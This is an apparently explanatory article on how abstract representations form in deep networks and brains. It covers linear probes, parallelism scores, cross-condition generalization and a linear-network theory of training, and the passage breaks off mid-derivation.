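# How abstract representations form and detach from input statistics in deep networks

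## What does it mean for a representation in a network to be abstract?

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a passage of text, into an output through a series of arithmetic stages. Each stage represents the input as a list of numbers. Some of these lists encode a concept, such as "square" or "French", in a form that stays the same across different pictures or sentences. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience call such a form abstract, though they do not all mean the same thing by the word. How networks form abstract representations bears on an older dispute about whether they learn general concepts or only the statistics of their training data.

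### Layers, training and the tools for looking inside

The stages are called layers, and each consists of units, or neurons. A unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple nonlinear function to it, commonly one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activation. For a given input, the activations in a layer form a vector, which is the input's representation at that layer. We can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A network with thirty layers has thirty representations of the same image, and a concept that is hard to find in one may be easy to find in another.

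The weights start out random, and training adjusts them by gradient descent. The network processes a batch of examples, and a loss function measures how far its outputs were from the right ones. The training program uses calculus to find which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes all the changes at once, and moves on to the next batch. Large language models learn this way from next-token prediction. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Nobody programs in concepts, but *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains why they form anyway. Training pushes the weights to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if doing so improves the predictions, and distinctions that never improve them don't form.

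Researchers track how a concept forms by saving checkpoints (copies of the weights at chosen moments in training) and running the same test on each. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports that in such tests, concepts related to trustworthiness become linearly separable early in pretraining, the opening phase of training on general text.

A concept is "linearly separable" in a layer if a linear probe can find it. To test this, a researcher collects the layer's representations for many inputs, labels each input with the property of interest, and fits a classifier that multiplies every activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. If the classifier also works on new inputs, the property can be read from the layer with simple arithmetic. The result depends heavily on which property the researcher picks. *A Survey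 on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nanda and colleagues probed a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Their probes for black against white discs reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When they relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", accuracy at the fourth layer rose to 99%. Even that accuracy doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds.

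A feature is a direction in a layer's activations that stands for one property. For example, the further an input's vector lies along a "furriness" direction, the furrier the thing in the input. Single neurons rarely line up with features. A layer seems to hold far more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, which researchers call superposition. Because the directions aren't exactly perpendicular, some of one feature's signal leaks into others.

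Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for separating features. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a much larger set of candidate features, with a penalty that keeps nearly all of them at zero for any one input. Templeton and colleagues used this method to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers still dispute whether the method recovers directions that the network uses. Beckmann and Queloz note cases in which features failed to generalise beyond the training data, split into several, or captured statistical artefacts.

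### Red squares and blue squares

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) built a theory of abstraction around a network that sorts pictures of red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. This is about the smallest case in which the question of abstraction can arise, with one concept (shape) and one context for it to vary in (colour).

Suppose a layer has four units, and each responds to only one kind of picture: red squares, red circles, blue squares or blue circles. A linear probe trained on all four kinds can identify squares without error by adding the red-square and blue-square units, so "square" is decodable. But a probe trained only on red pictures learns to compare the red-square unit with the red-circle unit. It performs at chance on blue pictures, because both of those units are zero and a different pair of units separates blue squares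 from blue circles.

Another layer might have one unit for squareness and one for redness. Changing a circle to a square then moves the squareness unit by the same amount in either colour, so the probe trained on red pictures also works on blue ones without retraining. The direction for "square" among red things is the average representation of the red squares minus that of the red circles, and the direction among blue things is calculated the same way. These two directions are at right angles in the lookup table and identical in the layer with a squareness unit. Real layers fall anywhere in between. The directions can also be identical without a dedicated squareness neuron, because rotating all the points together doesn't change the angles between directions.

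The directions that encode the same variable in different contexts can even oppose each other. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position and gaze*, researchers trained a classifier to tell left from right on screen, using brain activity related to a person's own position in a task with prey. The classifier scored 0.73 for the prey the person had chosen, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.32 for the prey the person had not chosen, so the activity still carried information about left and right, but the classifier tended to reverse them.

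Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, used a thought experiment to argue that decodability alone is weak evidence of abstraction. If every condition in an experiment is assigned a random pattern of activity across enough neurons, a linear classifier can decode any variable, provided the noise is modest, even though the random patterns don't reflect what the conditions have in common.

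The lookup table has the advantage that a linear probe can use it to pick out odd groupings, such as red squares together with blue circles. No linear probe can do this in the layer with one unit for shape and one for colour, so an abstract code gives up some flexibility, though perhaps not much. Bernardi and colleagues found that a moderately distorted version of the shape-and-colour layout supports both kinds of readout, and that the ensembles of neurons they recorded in monkeys did too.

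### The linear representation hypothesis

In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that in the word vectors a recurrent language model had learned, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". This has the same structure as the example of squares and circles, with gender in place of shape and royalty in place of colour. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues generalised the idea to the claim that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space, which became known as the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers with the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

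"Linear" had been used in several senses, which Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. It can mean that word pairs differing only in a given concept all differ along the same line, that a linear probe can measure the concept, or that adding a fixed vector changes the concept in the output, for instance from English to French, without changing unrelated concepts.

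Park and colleagues proved that these readings are connected. If word pairs such as "king" and "queen" share a direction among the vectors for output words, that direction predicts, by a linear formula, which member of a pair the model is more likely to output. Adding a corresponding direction to the vector for a context changes the output. They found shared directions for a variety of concepts in the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-2. Yang and colleagues show that the condition Park and colleagues formalised matches the case in which the "square" directions in red and in blue coincide exactly. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) traces such directions to the way a model learns the probabilities of different outputs in different contexts.

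This remains a hypothesis, and it has known exceptions. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on word analogy tests but below 30% on a larger benchmark. Two language models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, represent the days of the week in a circle, so the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. Some recurrent networks store a token's position in concentric layers. Such cases refute the strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction. The weak version, that some features are directions, can't really be refuted, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of those features.

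Lee and colleagues would therefore limit each claim to one model, one place in the network, one feature and one set of inputs. They also note that the proofs apply only to a model's last layer, while experiments keep finding the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and that nobody has a settled explanation for this difference.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the linear representation hypothesis is more than one hypothesis. Their example is a study of how language models refuse requests, in which Arditi and colleagues computed a single "refusal" vector and used it in two ways. They added the vector to the activations, where its length matters, and they removed the activations' component along it, where only the line it lies on matters. Both interventions worked, but Yao and colleagues think they support different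 claims, because a vector and a line are different mathematical objects.

### Four senses of "abstract"

In the example of the squares, "abstract" meant that a concept keeps the same direction across contexts. Yang and colleagues and many neuroscientists use the word this way, and work on the linear representation hypothesis tests the same property under another name. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* followed monkeys that learned a task with two sets of stimuli. Early in learning, a cell's preference for one context over the other in the first set was not significantly correlated with its preference in the second (−0.15). After learning, the correlation was 0.37. A representation can have a shared direction like this and still keep every other detail of the input.

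Invariance is a stricter criterion, under which a representation is abstract when it has discarded the other details of the input. For example, red squares and blue squares map to the same point, so no later layer could recover the colour. Bernardi and colleagues call this arrangement clustering and note that a layer that has discarded everything except one variable is useful only for tasks that depend on that variable. A whole layer of a language model could hardly be invariant in this way, since the next word may depend on any detail of the text, but a single feature can be. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to descriptions of the bridge in different languages and to images of it, while the rest of the activation vector can record which of these the input was. Studies that follow sparse-autoencoder features across languages or from layer to layer test this narrower form of invariance.

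When people call "animal" more abstract than "dog", they mean that it is more general, covering a broader range of things. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, estimated vectors in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words by kind and sub-kind. They reported that the vectors for broader and narrower concepts lie at predictable angles to each other. Lee and colleagues are wary of this evidence because even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Studies of whether a model learns the class or the single word first are also about generality. A general concept need not have a direction that is shared across contexts, since a network could have an "animal" feature that works in English but fails in French.

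Transfer concerns cases that the learner has never met. In *From Dionysius Emerges Apollo*, a dissertation on how people learn sequences, Wu (2025) found that people pick up abstract patterns and apply them to new sequences, which is transfer by the whole learner. Bernardi and colleagues also used transfer as their working definition of abstraction, but they tested whether a classifier trained in some conditions works in others. A probe that learns "square" from red pictures may succeed on blue ones it has never met, even though the network may have been trained on thousands of blue squares. Success also doesn't reveal the geometry of the representation, since a shared direction and a tight cluster would both allow it.

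### Input statistics and detachment

Input statistics are regularities that one can measure in the training data without training a network. In text, they include how often each word occurs and how often "dog" rather than "cat" follows "The best pet is a". In images, they include correlations between pixels. All learned representations come from such regularities, but a representation is detached from them if, once formed, it no longer varies with the particular tokens, contexts or frequencies it was learned from. Researchers can test for detachment by holding the concept fixed, varying the statistic and checking whether the encoding changes.

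A representation can be abstract without being detached from input statistics. Suppose that nine in ten squares in the training pictures are red and the rest are blue. The vector for "square" might point the same way in both colours but be shorter among the blue pictures, so a probe would make more mistakes on blue squares. The representation would then be abstract across colours but still depend on how often squares of each colour appeared in training.

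Lee and colleagues describe a test of this kind that Merullo and colleagues ran on the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B. The test asked whether a single linear map takes the representation of any country to that of its capital, and likewise for other relations. Such maps tended to exist when the two names often occur together in the training text, as countries and capitals do, but not when they rarely do, as with companies and their chief executives. Hernandez and colleagues had already found that models learn both kinds of fact well, so the difference lies in how the model represents the fact. The linear format correlates with how often the names occur together, but Lee and colleagues regard it as an open question whether frequency causes it.

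In vision, the input statistic might be how closely the average red square resembles the average red circle, pixel by pixel, compared with the average blue square. A network that relies on this resemblance will group pictures by colour as readily as by shape. If its representation of shape has detached from colour, the direction from square to circle in that representation should stay the same when the colour changes. Yang and colleagues trained a deep convolutional network on 3dshapes, a dataset of images of simple objects in varying colours and sizes. The match between the shape directions in the two colours did not rise steadily during training, and it levelled off well below a perfect 1.

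## How is abstraction measured?

Yang and colleagues tracked the parallelism score, which compares a concept's directions in different contexts, as their network trained on 3dshapes. Bernardi and colleagues introduced this score for their recordings from monkeys, along with cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP), which tests whether a linear probe trained in some contexts works in others. Both scores can be computed for brains and artificial networks from just the activations for each input and labels for its concept and context. They supplement an older measure, decoding accuracy, which is weaker evidence of abstraction than it seems.

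### Decoding accuracy

Decoding accuracy is the fraction of held-out inputs that a linear probe labels correctly after training on other inputs of the same kinds. With equal numbers of squares and circles, guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained on all four kinds of picture can score perfectly even if the layer doesn't arrange the kinds systematically, as in the lookup-table layer.

Layers with many units make it easy to decode a variable. If a set of points has no accidental alignments and the space has at least one dimension fewer than there are points, a flat boundary can divide the points into any two groups. Eight kinds of input need only seven dimensions, and a layer of a language model has thousands. With that many dimensions, noise is the main obstacle to decoding a variable, even one that nobody would recognise as a concept.

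Bernardi and colleagues measured shattering dimensionality, the decoding accuracy averaged over every way of splitting the conditions into two equal groups. They trained a small network on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was above 4. The eight digits can be split in 35 ways, and the average accuracy in the last hidden layer was 0.96, although the network was trained on just two of those splits. Only those two had a cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) significantly above chance.

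### The parallelism score

The direction for "square" among red things, u_red, is the average representation of red squares minus that of red circles. The direction u_blue is the same difference for blue things. The parallelism score is the cosine of the angle between u_red and u_blue, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths.

Suppose a layer has two units, with u_red = (2, 1) and u_blue = (2, −1). Changing a circle to a square raises the first unit by 2 for both colours, but it raises the second unit by 1 for red shapes and lowers it by 1 for blue ones. The dot product is 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3. Each vector has length √5, so the score is 3/5 = 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees.

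*Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) defines the score for inputs built from k two-valued variables. For any one variable, the other k − 1 variables have 2^(k−1) combinations of values, and each combination is a context with its own direction for that variable. The score is the average cosine over all pairs of these directions. If the pictures also came in two sizes, there would be four contexts, four directions for "square" and six cosines to average.

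A variable with more than two values can be scored by averaging over pairs of values. Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, gave people a task that combined a logical rule, a sensory rule and a motor rule, each with four options. They calculated a score for each pair of logical rules, such as "both" and "either", using the 16 combinations of sensory and motor rules as contexts, and averaged the scores over all pairs. They repeated the procedure for the sensory and motor rules.

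These methods assume that the researcher knows which square goes with which circle. Bernardi and colleagues avoided this assumption because the pairing that makes sense to an experimenter might not be the one the brain uses. Four conditions on each side of a split can be paired in 24 ways, and they reported the highest average cosine among the 24. Taking the highest score raises the result even for random data, so any baseline has to take the highest score from the same number of pairings. In tests on artificial networks, the researcher usually builds the inputs and knows the pairing, so Yang and colleagues and Alleman and colleagues fix it. Scores from the two procedures are therefore not directly comparable.

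### Cross-condition generalization performance

CCGP for shape is the accuracy of a shape probe trained on red pictures and tested on blue ones, averaged with the accuracy of one trained on blue and tested on red. As with decoding accuracy, guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

The held-out contexts determine which kind of abstraction the score measures. A probe that generalises from red to blue shows abstraction across colour, but it might still fail on small squares after training on large ones. When several variables differ, researchers must also choose how many contexts to train on. Alleman and colleagues trained the probe in one context and tested it in all the others. With eight conditions, Bernardi and colleagues trained on three from each side of a split, tested on the remaining one from each side, and averaged over all 16 ways of doing this. Training on more contexts usually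 raises the score, since a probe that has to separate three pairs at once is more likely to find a direction that also separates the fourth. Two published CCGP values may therefore differ because the studies used different splits.

Yang and colleagues derived a formula that connects the two scores. If α is the parallelism score, the error of a probe carried from red to blue is approximately

error ≈ Φ(−α × |u_blue| / 2σ)

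where |u_blue| is the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, σ is the standard deviation of the noise among blue pictures along the probe's direction, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

The formula follows from treating the blue squares and the blue circles as two clouds of points. The probe only measures position along u_red, where the distance between the clouds' centres is multiplied by α, the cosine of the angle between u_red and the line joining the centres. The probe misclassifies an image when noise carries it past the midpoint, which is half this reduced distance from each centre.

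In the two-unit example, |u_blue| is √5, or about 2.24. Along the red direction, the centre of the blue squares is 0.6 × 2.24 / 2 = 0.67 from the midpoint. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, that distance is 1.34 standard deviations, and the probe mislabels about 9% of blue pictures. If the directions were parallel, the distance would be 2.24 standard deviations and the error about 1.3%. A drop in the parallelism score from 1 to 0.6 therefore makes errors about seven times as common here.

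A negative score gives an error above one half, as with the reversed code for left and right in the human hippocampus. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* compared the classifier's accuracy with its accuracy for shuffled labels using a two-tailed test, which detects unusually low accuracy as well as unusually high accuracy. A one-tailed test for above-chance accuracy would have missed the reversed code.

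The formula assumes that the probe's direction is exactly u_red, though a fitted probe's may differ, and that the blue noise is roughly normal along that direction. It also places the probe's threshold midway between the two blue averages. An ordinary CCGP test keeps the threshold learned from the red pictures, so the real error can be higher than the formula predicts. Yang and colleagues found that the formula agreed well with the measured error of a deep network trained on synthetic data.

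### What counts as chance

A random arrangement of eight conditions has a CCGP of 0.5 on average, but a single one may score 0.4 or 0.6 by chance. Researchers therefore need to know how widely these scores vary, which Bernardi and colleagues estimated in two ways.

One was a shuffle. For each neuron separately, they randomly reassigned the condition labels across trials and recalculated the score, repeating the process 1,000 times for the parallelism score. This preserves each neuron's overall range of activity but destroys nearly everything else, including the information that allows decoding.

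The other, called a geometric random model, keeps the conditions distinct but removes any meaningful relation between them. They moved each condition's cloud of points to a random location, rescaled the locations to preserve the total variance between conditions, and shuffled the order of the neurons within each cloud so that the noise kept its shape but lost its orientation. Many variables remain decodable in this arrangement, which makes it a fair baseline for CCGP.

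For each score they used whichever baseline gave the wider spread, which was the shuffle for decoding accuracy and the parallelism score, and the random geometry for CCGP. They treated values more than two standard deviations from chance as significant. CCGP probably varies more under the random geometry because a held-out condition may fall well to one side of the boundary, whereas shuffling leaves the conditions almost on top of each other, so a probe gets close to half the answers right every time.

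Bernardi and colleagues advise against judging "context" by whether it scores better than most of the 35 splits, because the splits overlap and all describe the same eight points. This comparison can rank the variables but can't show that the best one is better than chance.

A parallelism score can be statistically significant and still small. Ito and colleagues tested significance by shuffling the labels 1,000 times and correcting for the number of brain regions tested. In the regions with significant scores, the average was 0.15 for sensory rules, 0.22 for logical rules and 0.29 for motor rules. A cosine of 0.15 corresponds to an angle of about 81 degrees, only slightly below the roughly 90 degrees expected between random directions. Noise in the brain scans probably explains some of the low scores, since errors in the averaged activity push the cosine towards zero.

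### Monkeys that had to infer a hidden rule

Bernardi and colleagues developed these measures to study how the brain represents something an animal can't see. Two monkeys looked at one of four familiar fractal images while holding down a button, and then had to release it or keep holding. Correct responses to two of the images earned a drink. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules switched without warning. Every image then required the opposite response, and the reward for a correct response changed for two of the images. The monkeys had to work out which of the two sets of rules, or contexts, was in force.

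They seemed to track the context. After a switch they got the first image wrong, as expected, but then performed above chance on images they had not yet seen under the new rules. A large lookup table of trial sequences could also have produced this behaviour, so the behaviour doesn't prove that the brain represents context as such.

The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. The task had eight conditions, with four images in each of two contexts. Just before a new image could affect the neurons, all three areas represented the context and the reward on the previous trial in an abstract format, according to both CCGP and the parallelism score. The two prefrontal areas also represented the monkey's previous action in an abstract format. A probe could decode the action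 from the hippocampus, but CCGP for the action was not above chance there.

Decoding and abstraction differed most clearly after the image appeared, when a probe could decode the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with an accuracy of about 0.9 but CCGP was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex before the image, decoding accuracy was also about 0.9 but CCGP was about 0.8, so decoding accuracy alone would not have distinguished the two cases.

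Bernardi and colleagues also compared the monkeys' correct trials with their error trials. CCGP for context was significantly lower on error trials, by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate cortex. Decoding accuracy did not fall significantly, which they interpret as evidence that behaviour depends on the geometry. But decoding accuracy did fall, by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 respectively. In the two prefrontal areas, this is almost the same as the drop in CCGP, but the decoding estimates were about three times as noisy. The data are therefore compatible with both measures falling together, which weakens the evidence for their interpretation.

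### When the scores disagree

A variable can often be decoded accurately even when its CCGP is at chance, and which variables show this pattern can differ between individuals as well as between brain areas. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* describes two monkeys performing the same task, in which a visual cue indicated a rule. Shortly after the cue appeared, the first monkey's neurons represented the cue's shape in an abstract format, while the rule was decodable but had chance CCGP. In the second monkey, the rule had the highest CCGP and the cue's shape was at chance. The difference suggests that the first monkey grouped the cues by appearance and the second by the rule they indicated.

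A high parallelism score with poor generalization is rarer, but it can occur in a simple geometry. The score doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so it is still 1 if u_red is (2, 0) and u_blue is (0.4, 0). With the same noise as before, the formula gives an error of about 34% on blue pictures, because the blue squares and blue circles are too close together.

The whole set of blue pictures can also shift along the shape direction. Suppose the average red circle is at (0, 0), the red square at (2, 0), the blue circle at (3, 3) and the blue square at (5, 3). The shape direction is (2, 0) in both colours and the colour direction is (3, 3) for both shapes, so each variable has a parallelism score of 1. A probe trained on red pictures learns to classify a picture as a square if the first unit exceeds 1. Both blue averages exceed 1, so the probe classifies nearly every blue picture as a square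 and scores about 50%. If moving the threshold to the middle of the blue pictures restores its accuracy, the direction was shared and only the offset was wrong, so the low score alone doesn't show that the concept isn't abstract. Bernardi and colleagues note that high parallelism leads to high CCGP when the directions for different variables are roughly perpendicular and the noise is even in all directions. If the noise is stretched in one direction, a fitted probe may tilt away from the line between the averages.

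Conversely, a network with a mediocre parallelism score can generalize very well when the noise is low. If the noise in the two-unit example had a standard deviation of 0.2, the score would still be 0.6, but the error on blue pictures would be only about 0.04%. Alleman and colleagues found several cases in which networks with very different parallelism scores had similar CCGP, particularly when the networks had few outputs to learn. Yang and colleagues saw something similar in Gemma 4, an open language model. When they removed a nonlinear step just before the layer they were measuring, the parallelism score rose for all 18 of their concepts, each a switch between two languages, but probe accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on average.

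Neither score distinguishes a shared direction from a tight cluster, so neither shows whether the layer has discarded the context. In their review of such measures, *Neural population geometry*, Chung and Abbott (2021) emphasise that the abstract representations in the monkey study kept information about other variables. A researcher can check whether a network layer does the same by training a second probe to decode colour from it. The scores also don't track a single feature through training. For that, researchers use crosscoders, a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several checkpoints.

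### Transfer to a task with new words

Abstraction can also be measured without examining activations, by testing whether learning one task helps a model learn another with the same structure. *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?* (An, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used a grammar as the shared structure. The models had to translate English-like sentences into a logical notation that lists a predicate followed by its agent, theme and recipient.

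The target task, B, used an existing benchmark, COGS. Its training examples deliberately left out structures that appeared in the test. They nested clauses at most two deep and attached modifiers only to objects, whereas the test nested clauses up to twelve deep and attached modifiers to subjects. A model trained only on these examples should do badly, so other training could improve its performance.

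That help could come from task A, which had the same grammar as B but a new vocabulary, apart from a few symbols such as full stops and brackets. An and colleagues trained one copy of the model on A and then B, a control copy only on B, and a third copy on a contrast task, C, and then B. Task C had the same vocabulary and source sentences as A, but its output rules had the reverse word order. If training on C helped as much as training on A, the benefit would come from general practice with translation rather than from the grammar.

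The comparison used T5-Base and GPT2-Medium, two language models from around 2019. The control copy of T5 got 18.7% of the test translations exactly right, the copy that had first learned A got 71.9%, and the copy that had first learned C got 16.0%. The corresponding figures for GPT-2 were 8.0%, 47.9% and 8.1%. Each figure is an average over six runs, with two random seeds for each of three vocabularies.

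The percentages are of historical interest, since far more capable models have replaced both. But the contrast task is still a good idea, because without it the gain could be due to 100,000 extra training steps or familiarity with the format. The shared full stops and brackets can't explain the gain either, because C had them too.

The copy that learned A must have kept something that made the grammar of B easier to learn. Because the method tests the whole model, the score doesn't show whether this was a shared direction, a circuit in the weights or a better starting point for further training. The model also keeps learning during the test, whereas a probe is applied to a frozen layer. A model could have a high transfer score and a low parallelism score in a particular layer.

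### Four ways to get a misleading score

A network's inputs may already be abstract. Ito and colleagues gave their artificial networks one input unit for each rule, so replacing "both" with "either" changed the same two numbers whatever the other rules were. The parallelism score of such inputs is exactly 1. When measuring the networks, Ito and colleagues added noise to the inputs to make the input features less neatly separated.

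The same problem is less obvious in pictures. Pure red and pure blue shapes on a black background have a parallelism score of 0 in raw pixels, because the two colours use different channels. On a white background the score is 0.5, because drawing a shape in either colour switches off the green channel. Papers that report a score of 0.5 for a hidden layer should therefore also report the score for the raw pixels.

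The simplest check is to calculate the score for the inputs and report how much the network adds. Alleman and colleagues use kernel alignment, a more general comparison. They make a table of how similar each pair of inputs is in the hidden layer, then correlate it with matching tables for the raw inputs and the target outputs. If the layer's table resembles the input table, the network has mostly kept the structure it received. Researchers can also choose concepts with little support in the inputs. For example, Bernardi and colleagues trained their network to group the handwritten digits 1 and 3, which look very different, as odd numbers.

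Untrained networks can also score well, because a wide layer with random weights roughly preserves the angles between its inputs. It therefore keeps any parallelism they had, and a probe can decode a great deal from it. Running the same test on a copy of the network with random weights controls for this. Alleman and colleagues report their measures both at initialisation and after training. Ito and colleagues found significantly higher parallelism scores in networks that had first practised the individual rules than in one that had not, which performed at chance on the full task. The difference held even with noisy inputs.

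A probe trained on text from one context can succeed in another just because the two share words. For example, a past-tense probe trained on recipes can succeed on news reports by detecting "was", even if the model represents the past tense differently in each. The two contexts should therefore share no tokens that reveal the concept. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* applied a similar control to colours. It trained a classifier to tell apart two contexts signalled by blue and green, then tested it when pink and khaki signalled them. By the end of the monkeys' training, the classifier worked on the new colours, which it could not have done by recognising the old ones.

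Finally, two contexts provide only one angle, which can be small by chance. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions but 0.7 in two. Small angles can also arise by chance in a layer with thousands of units if its activations vary mostly along a few directions, so it is better to estimate the chance level from shuffled data than from the number of units. More contexts also help. Yang and colleagues used 80 word pairs, such as "man" and "hombre", for each of their 18 language concepts. With that many, a researcher can hold out each context in turn and report the worst result as well as the average, which would reveal a concept that is abstract across most contexts but fails in one.

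Results can also vary between training runs, so a single run may not be representative. Bernardi and colleagues trained networks on a simulation of the monkeys' task, and the networks' geometry matched that of the brain recordings in many runs but not all. Alleman and colleagues averaged their simulations over 20 networks with different random starting weights. Few researchers can afford to train a large language model several times, so most scores for such models describe a single training run.

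## Why does training line up a concept's direction across contexts?

Yang and colleagues set out to predict the parallelism score at every moment of training in a linear network simple enough to solve exactly. Its layers only multiply and add, with no nonlinear step between them. Researchers have used linear networks to model learning before, for example in Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli's theory of how semantic knowledge develops. A linear network's output is always a weighted sum of its inputs, but its weights still change in a complicated way during training because its layers multiply each other.

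### A shape mode and an interaction mode

The network has one hidden layer. One weight matrix turns the input into the hidden representation, and another, the readout, turns that into the output. Training compares the output with a target vector. For the red and blue squares and circles, the target could be (s, c), where s is 1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and c is 1 for red and −1 for blue.

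The average representation of each kind of picture always has the form

M + s × S + c × C + s × c × I

where M, S, C and I are vectors. M is what all four kinds share, S is the effect of shape and C is the effect of colour. The product s × c is 1 for red squares and blue circles and −1 for the other two kinds, so I, the interaction, captures whatever depends on the combination. Yang and colleagues call these components modes. They treat the shape mode as the signal and the interaction mode as the noise.

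The shape direction is then 2(S + I) among red things and 2(S − I) among blue things. Only the interaction can make these two directions differ. If S and I are at right angles, the dot product of the directions is 4(|S|² − |I|²), and each has a squared length of 4(|S|² + |I|²). The parallelism score is therefore

(|S|² − |I|²) / (|S|² + |I|²) = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

where ν = |I|² / |S|² is the strength of the interaction relative to the signal.

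The two-unit layer with directions (2, 1) and (2, −1) has S = (1, 0) and I = (0, 0.5), so ν is 0.25 and the score is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6, as before. In the lookup-table layer, S and I are equally long, so ν is 1 and the score is 0. The score is negative when the interaction is stronger than the signal.

Inputs and targets each have a value of ν, written ν_x and ν_y. Pure red and blue shapes on a black background have a parallelism score of 0 in raw pixels, so their ν_x is 1. On a white background, their ν_x is one third. The target (s, c) has no interaction component, so its ν_y is 0. Adding a third entry to make the target (s, c, 0.2sc) raises ν_y to 0.2² = 0.04.

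### How the two modes grow

In the linear network, each mode grows independently of the others. Let h be a mode's strength in the hidden layer, and let x and y be its strengths in the inputs and targets. Yang and colleagues derive

rate of growth of h = 2γxyh / (1 + γh)²

where γ is a constant that is larger when the penalty on large readout weights is weaker.

A mode grows faster if it is strong in the inputs, because the weights receive a larger signal, and if it is strong in the targets, because fitting it removes more error. It also grows faster if the hidden layer already contains some of it, since the readout can only use what the hidden layer contains. The denominator slows the growth once the readout fits the mode well. Growth never fully stops, because a stronger hidden signal lets the readout produce the same output with smaller weights, which lowers the penalty.

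Late in training γh is much larger than 1, so the rate is approximately 2xy/(γh). A quantity whose growth rate is inversely proportional to its size grows as the square root of time. Here, h approaches 2√(xyt/γ) after time t, whatever value it started from. When we divide the interaction's strength by the signal's, t and γ cancel and the ratio is √(ν_x ν_y). The score at the end of training is therefore

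(1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

With ν_x = 1 and ν_y = 0.04, the square root is 0.2 and the hidden layer's final score is 0.8/1.2 = 0.67, which is between the inputs' score of 0 and the targets' score of 0.92.

Because the law multiplies the two ratios, the final score is 1 if either is zero. Labels that name shape and colour separately have ν_y = 0, so a network trained on them should become perfectly abstract even if its inputs are not. This agrees with a proof by Wang, Johnston and Fusi that, for any number of concepts, networks have perfect abstraction in their last layer when the loss is at its global minimum. The law of Yang and colleagues also covers targets with ν_y above zero. In next-token prediction, for example, ν_y may be well above zero because the target is one token sampled from many possible continuations.

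### Why the score can rise and then fall

Early in training, the modes are weak and γh is close to zero, so each mode grows exponentially at a rate proportional to xy. The interaction mode's rate is ν_x ν_y times the signal's. In the example with ν_x = 1 and ν_y = 0.04, the interaction mode grows by 20% while the shape mode grows a hundredfold. Random starting weights roughly preserve the geometry of the inputs, so ν starts near 1 and the score starts near 0. After the hundredfold growth, ν is about 0.012 and the score is 0.98.

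Once the shape mode is strong enough for the readout to fit it, its growth slows. The interaction mode is still weak and keeps growing exponentially, though slowly. As it catches up, ν climbs back from 0.012 towards 0.2, and the score falls to 0.67. Yang and colleagues prove that this overshoot happens whenever ν_x ν_y is between 0 and 1 and the score starts below its final value.

With smaller starting weights, the exponential phase lasts longer and the score overshoots more, peaking closer to 1. With large starting weights, the score barely rises above its final value. Researchers call the first regime rich learning and the second lazy learning, because in the second the network fits its targets while changing its representations relatively little.

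The time spent near the peak also grows in proportion to the logarithm of one over the starting strength of the weights, so each tenfold reduction in that strength adds about the same amount of time. Since real training runs stop after a fixed number of steps, a network that started with small enough weights would look perfectly abstract at its last checkpoint even if its score would eventually have fallen. We therefore can't tell from a high score in a finished model whether the score would last with more training.

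### When depth helps

A network with several hidden layers transforms the modes repeatedly. Yang and colleagues assume that all the layers contribute equally to the growth of each mode. Under that assumption, each layer multiplies ν by the same factor, and at the end of training the values of ν are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from the inputs to the targets. The last of L hidden layers has

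ν = ν_x^(1/(L+1)) × ν_y^(L/(L+1))

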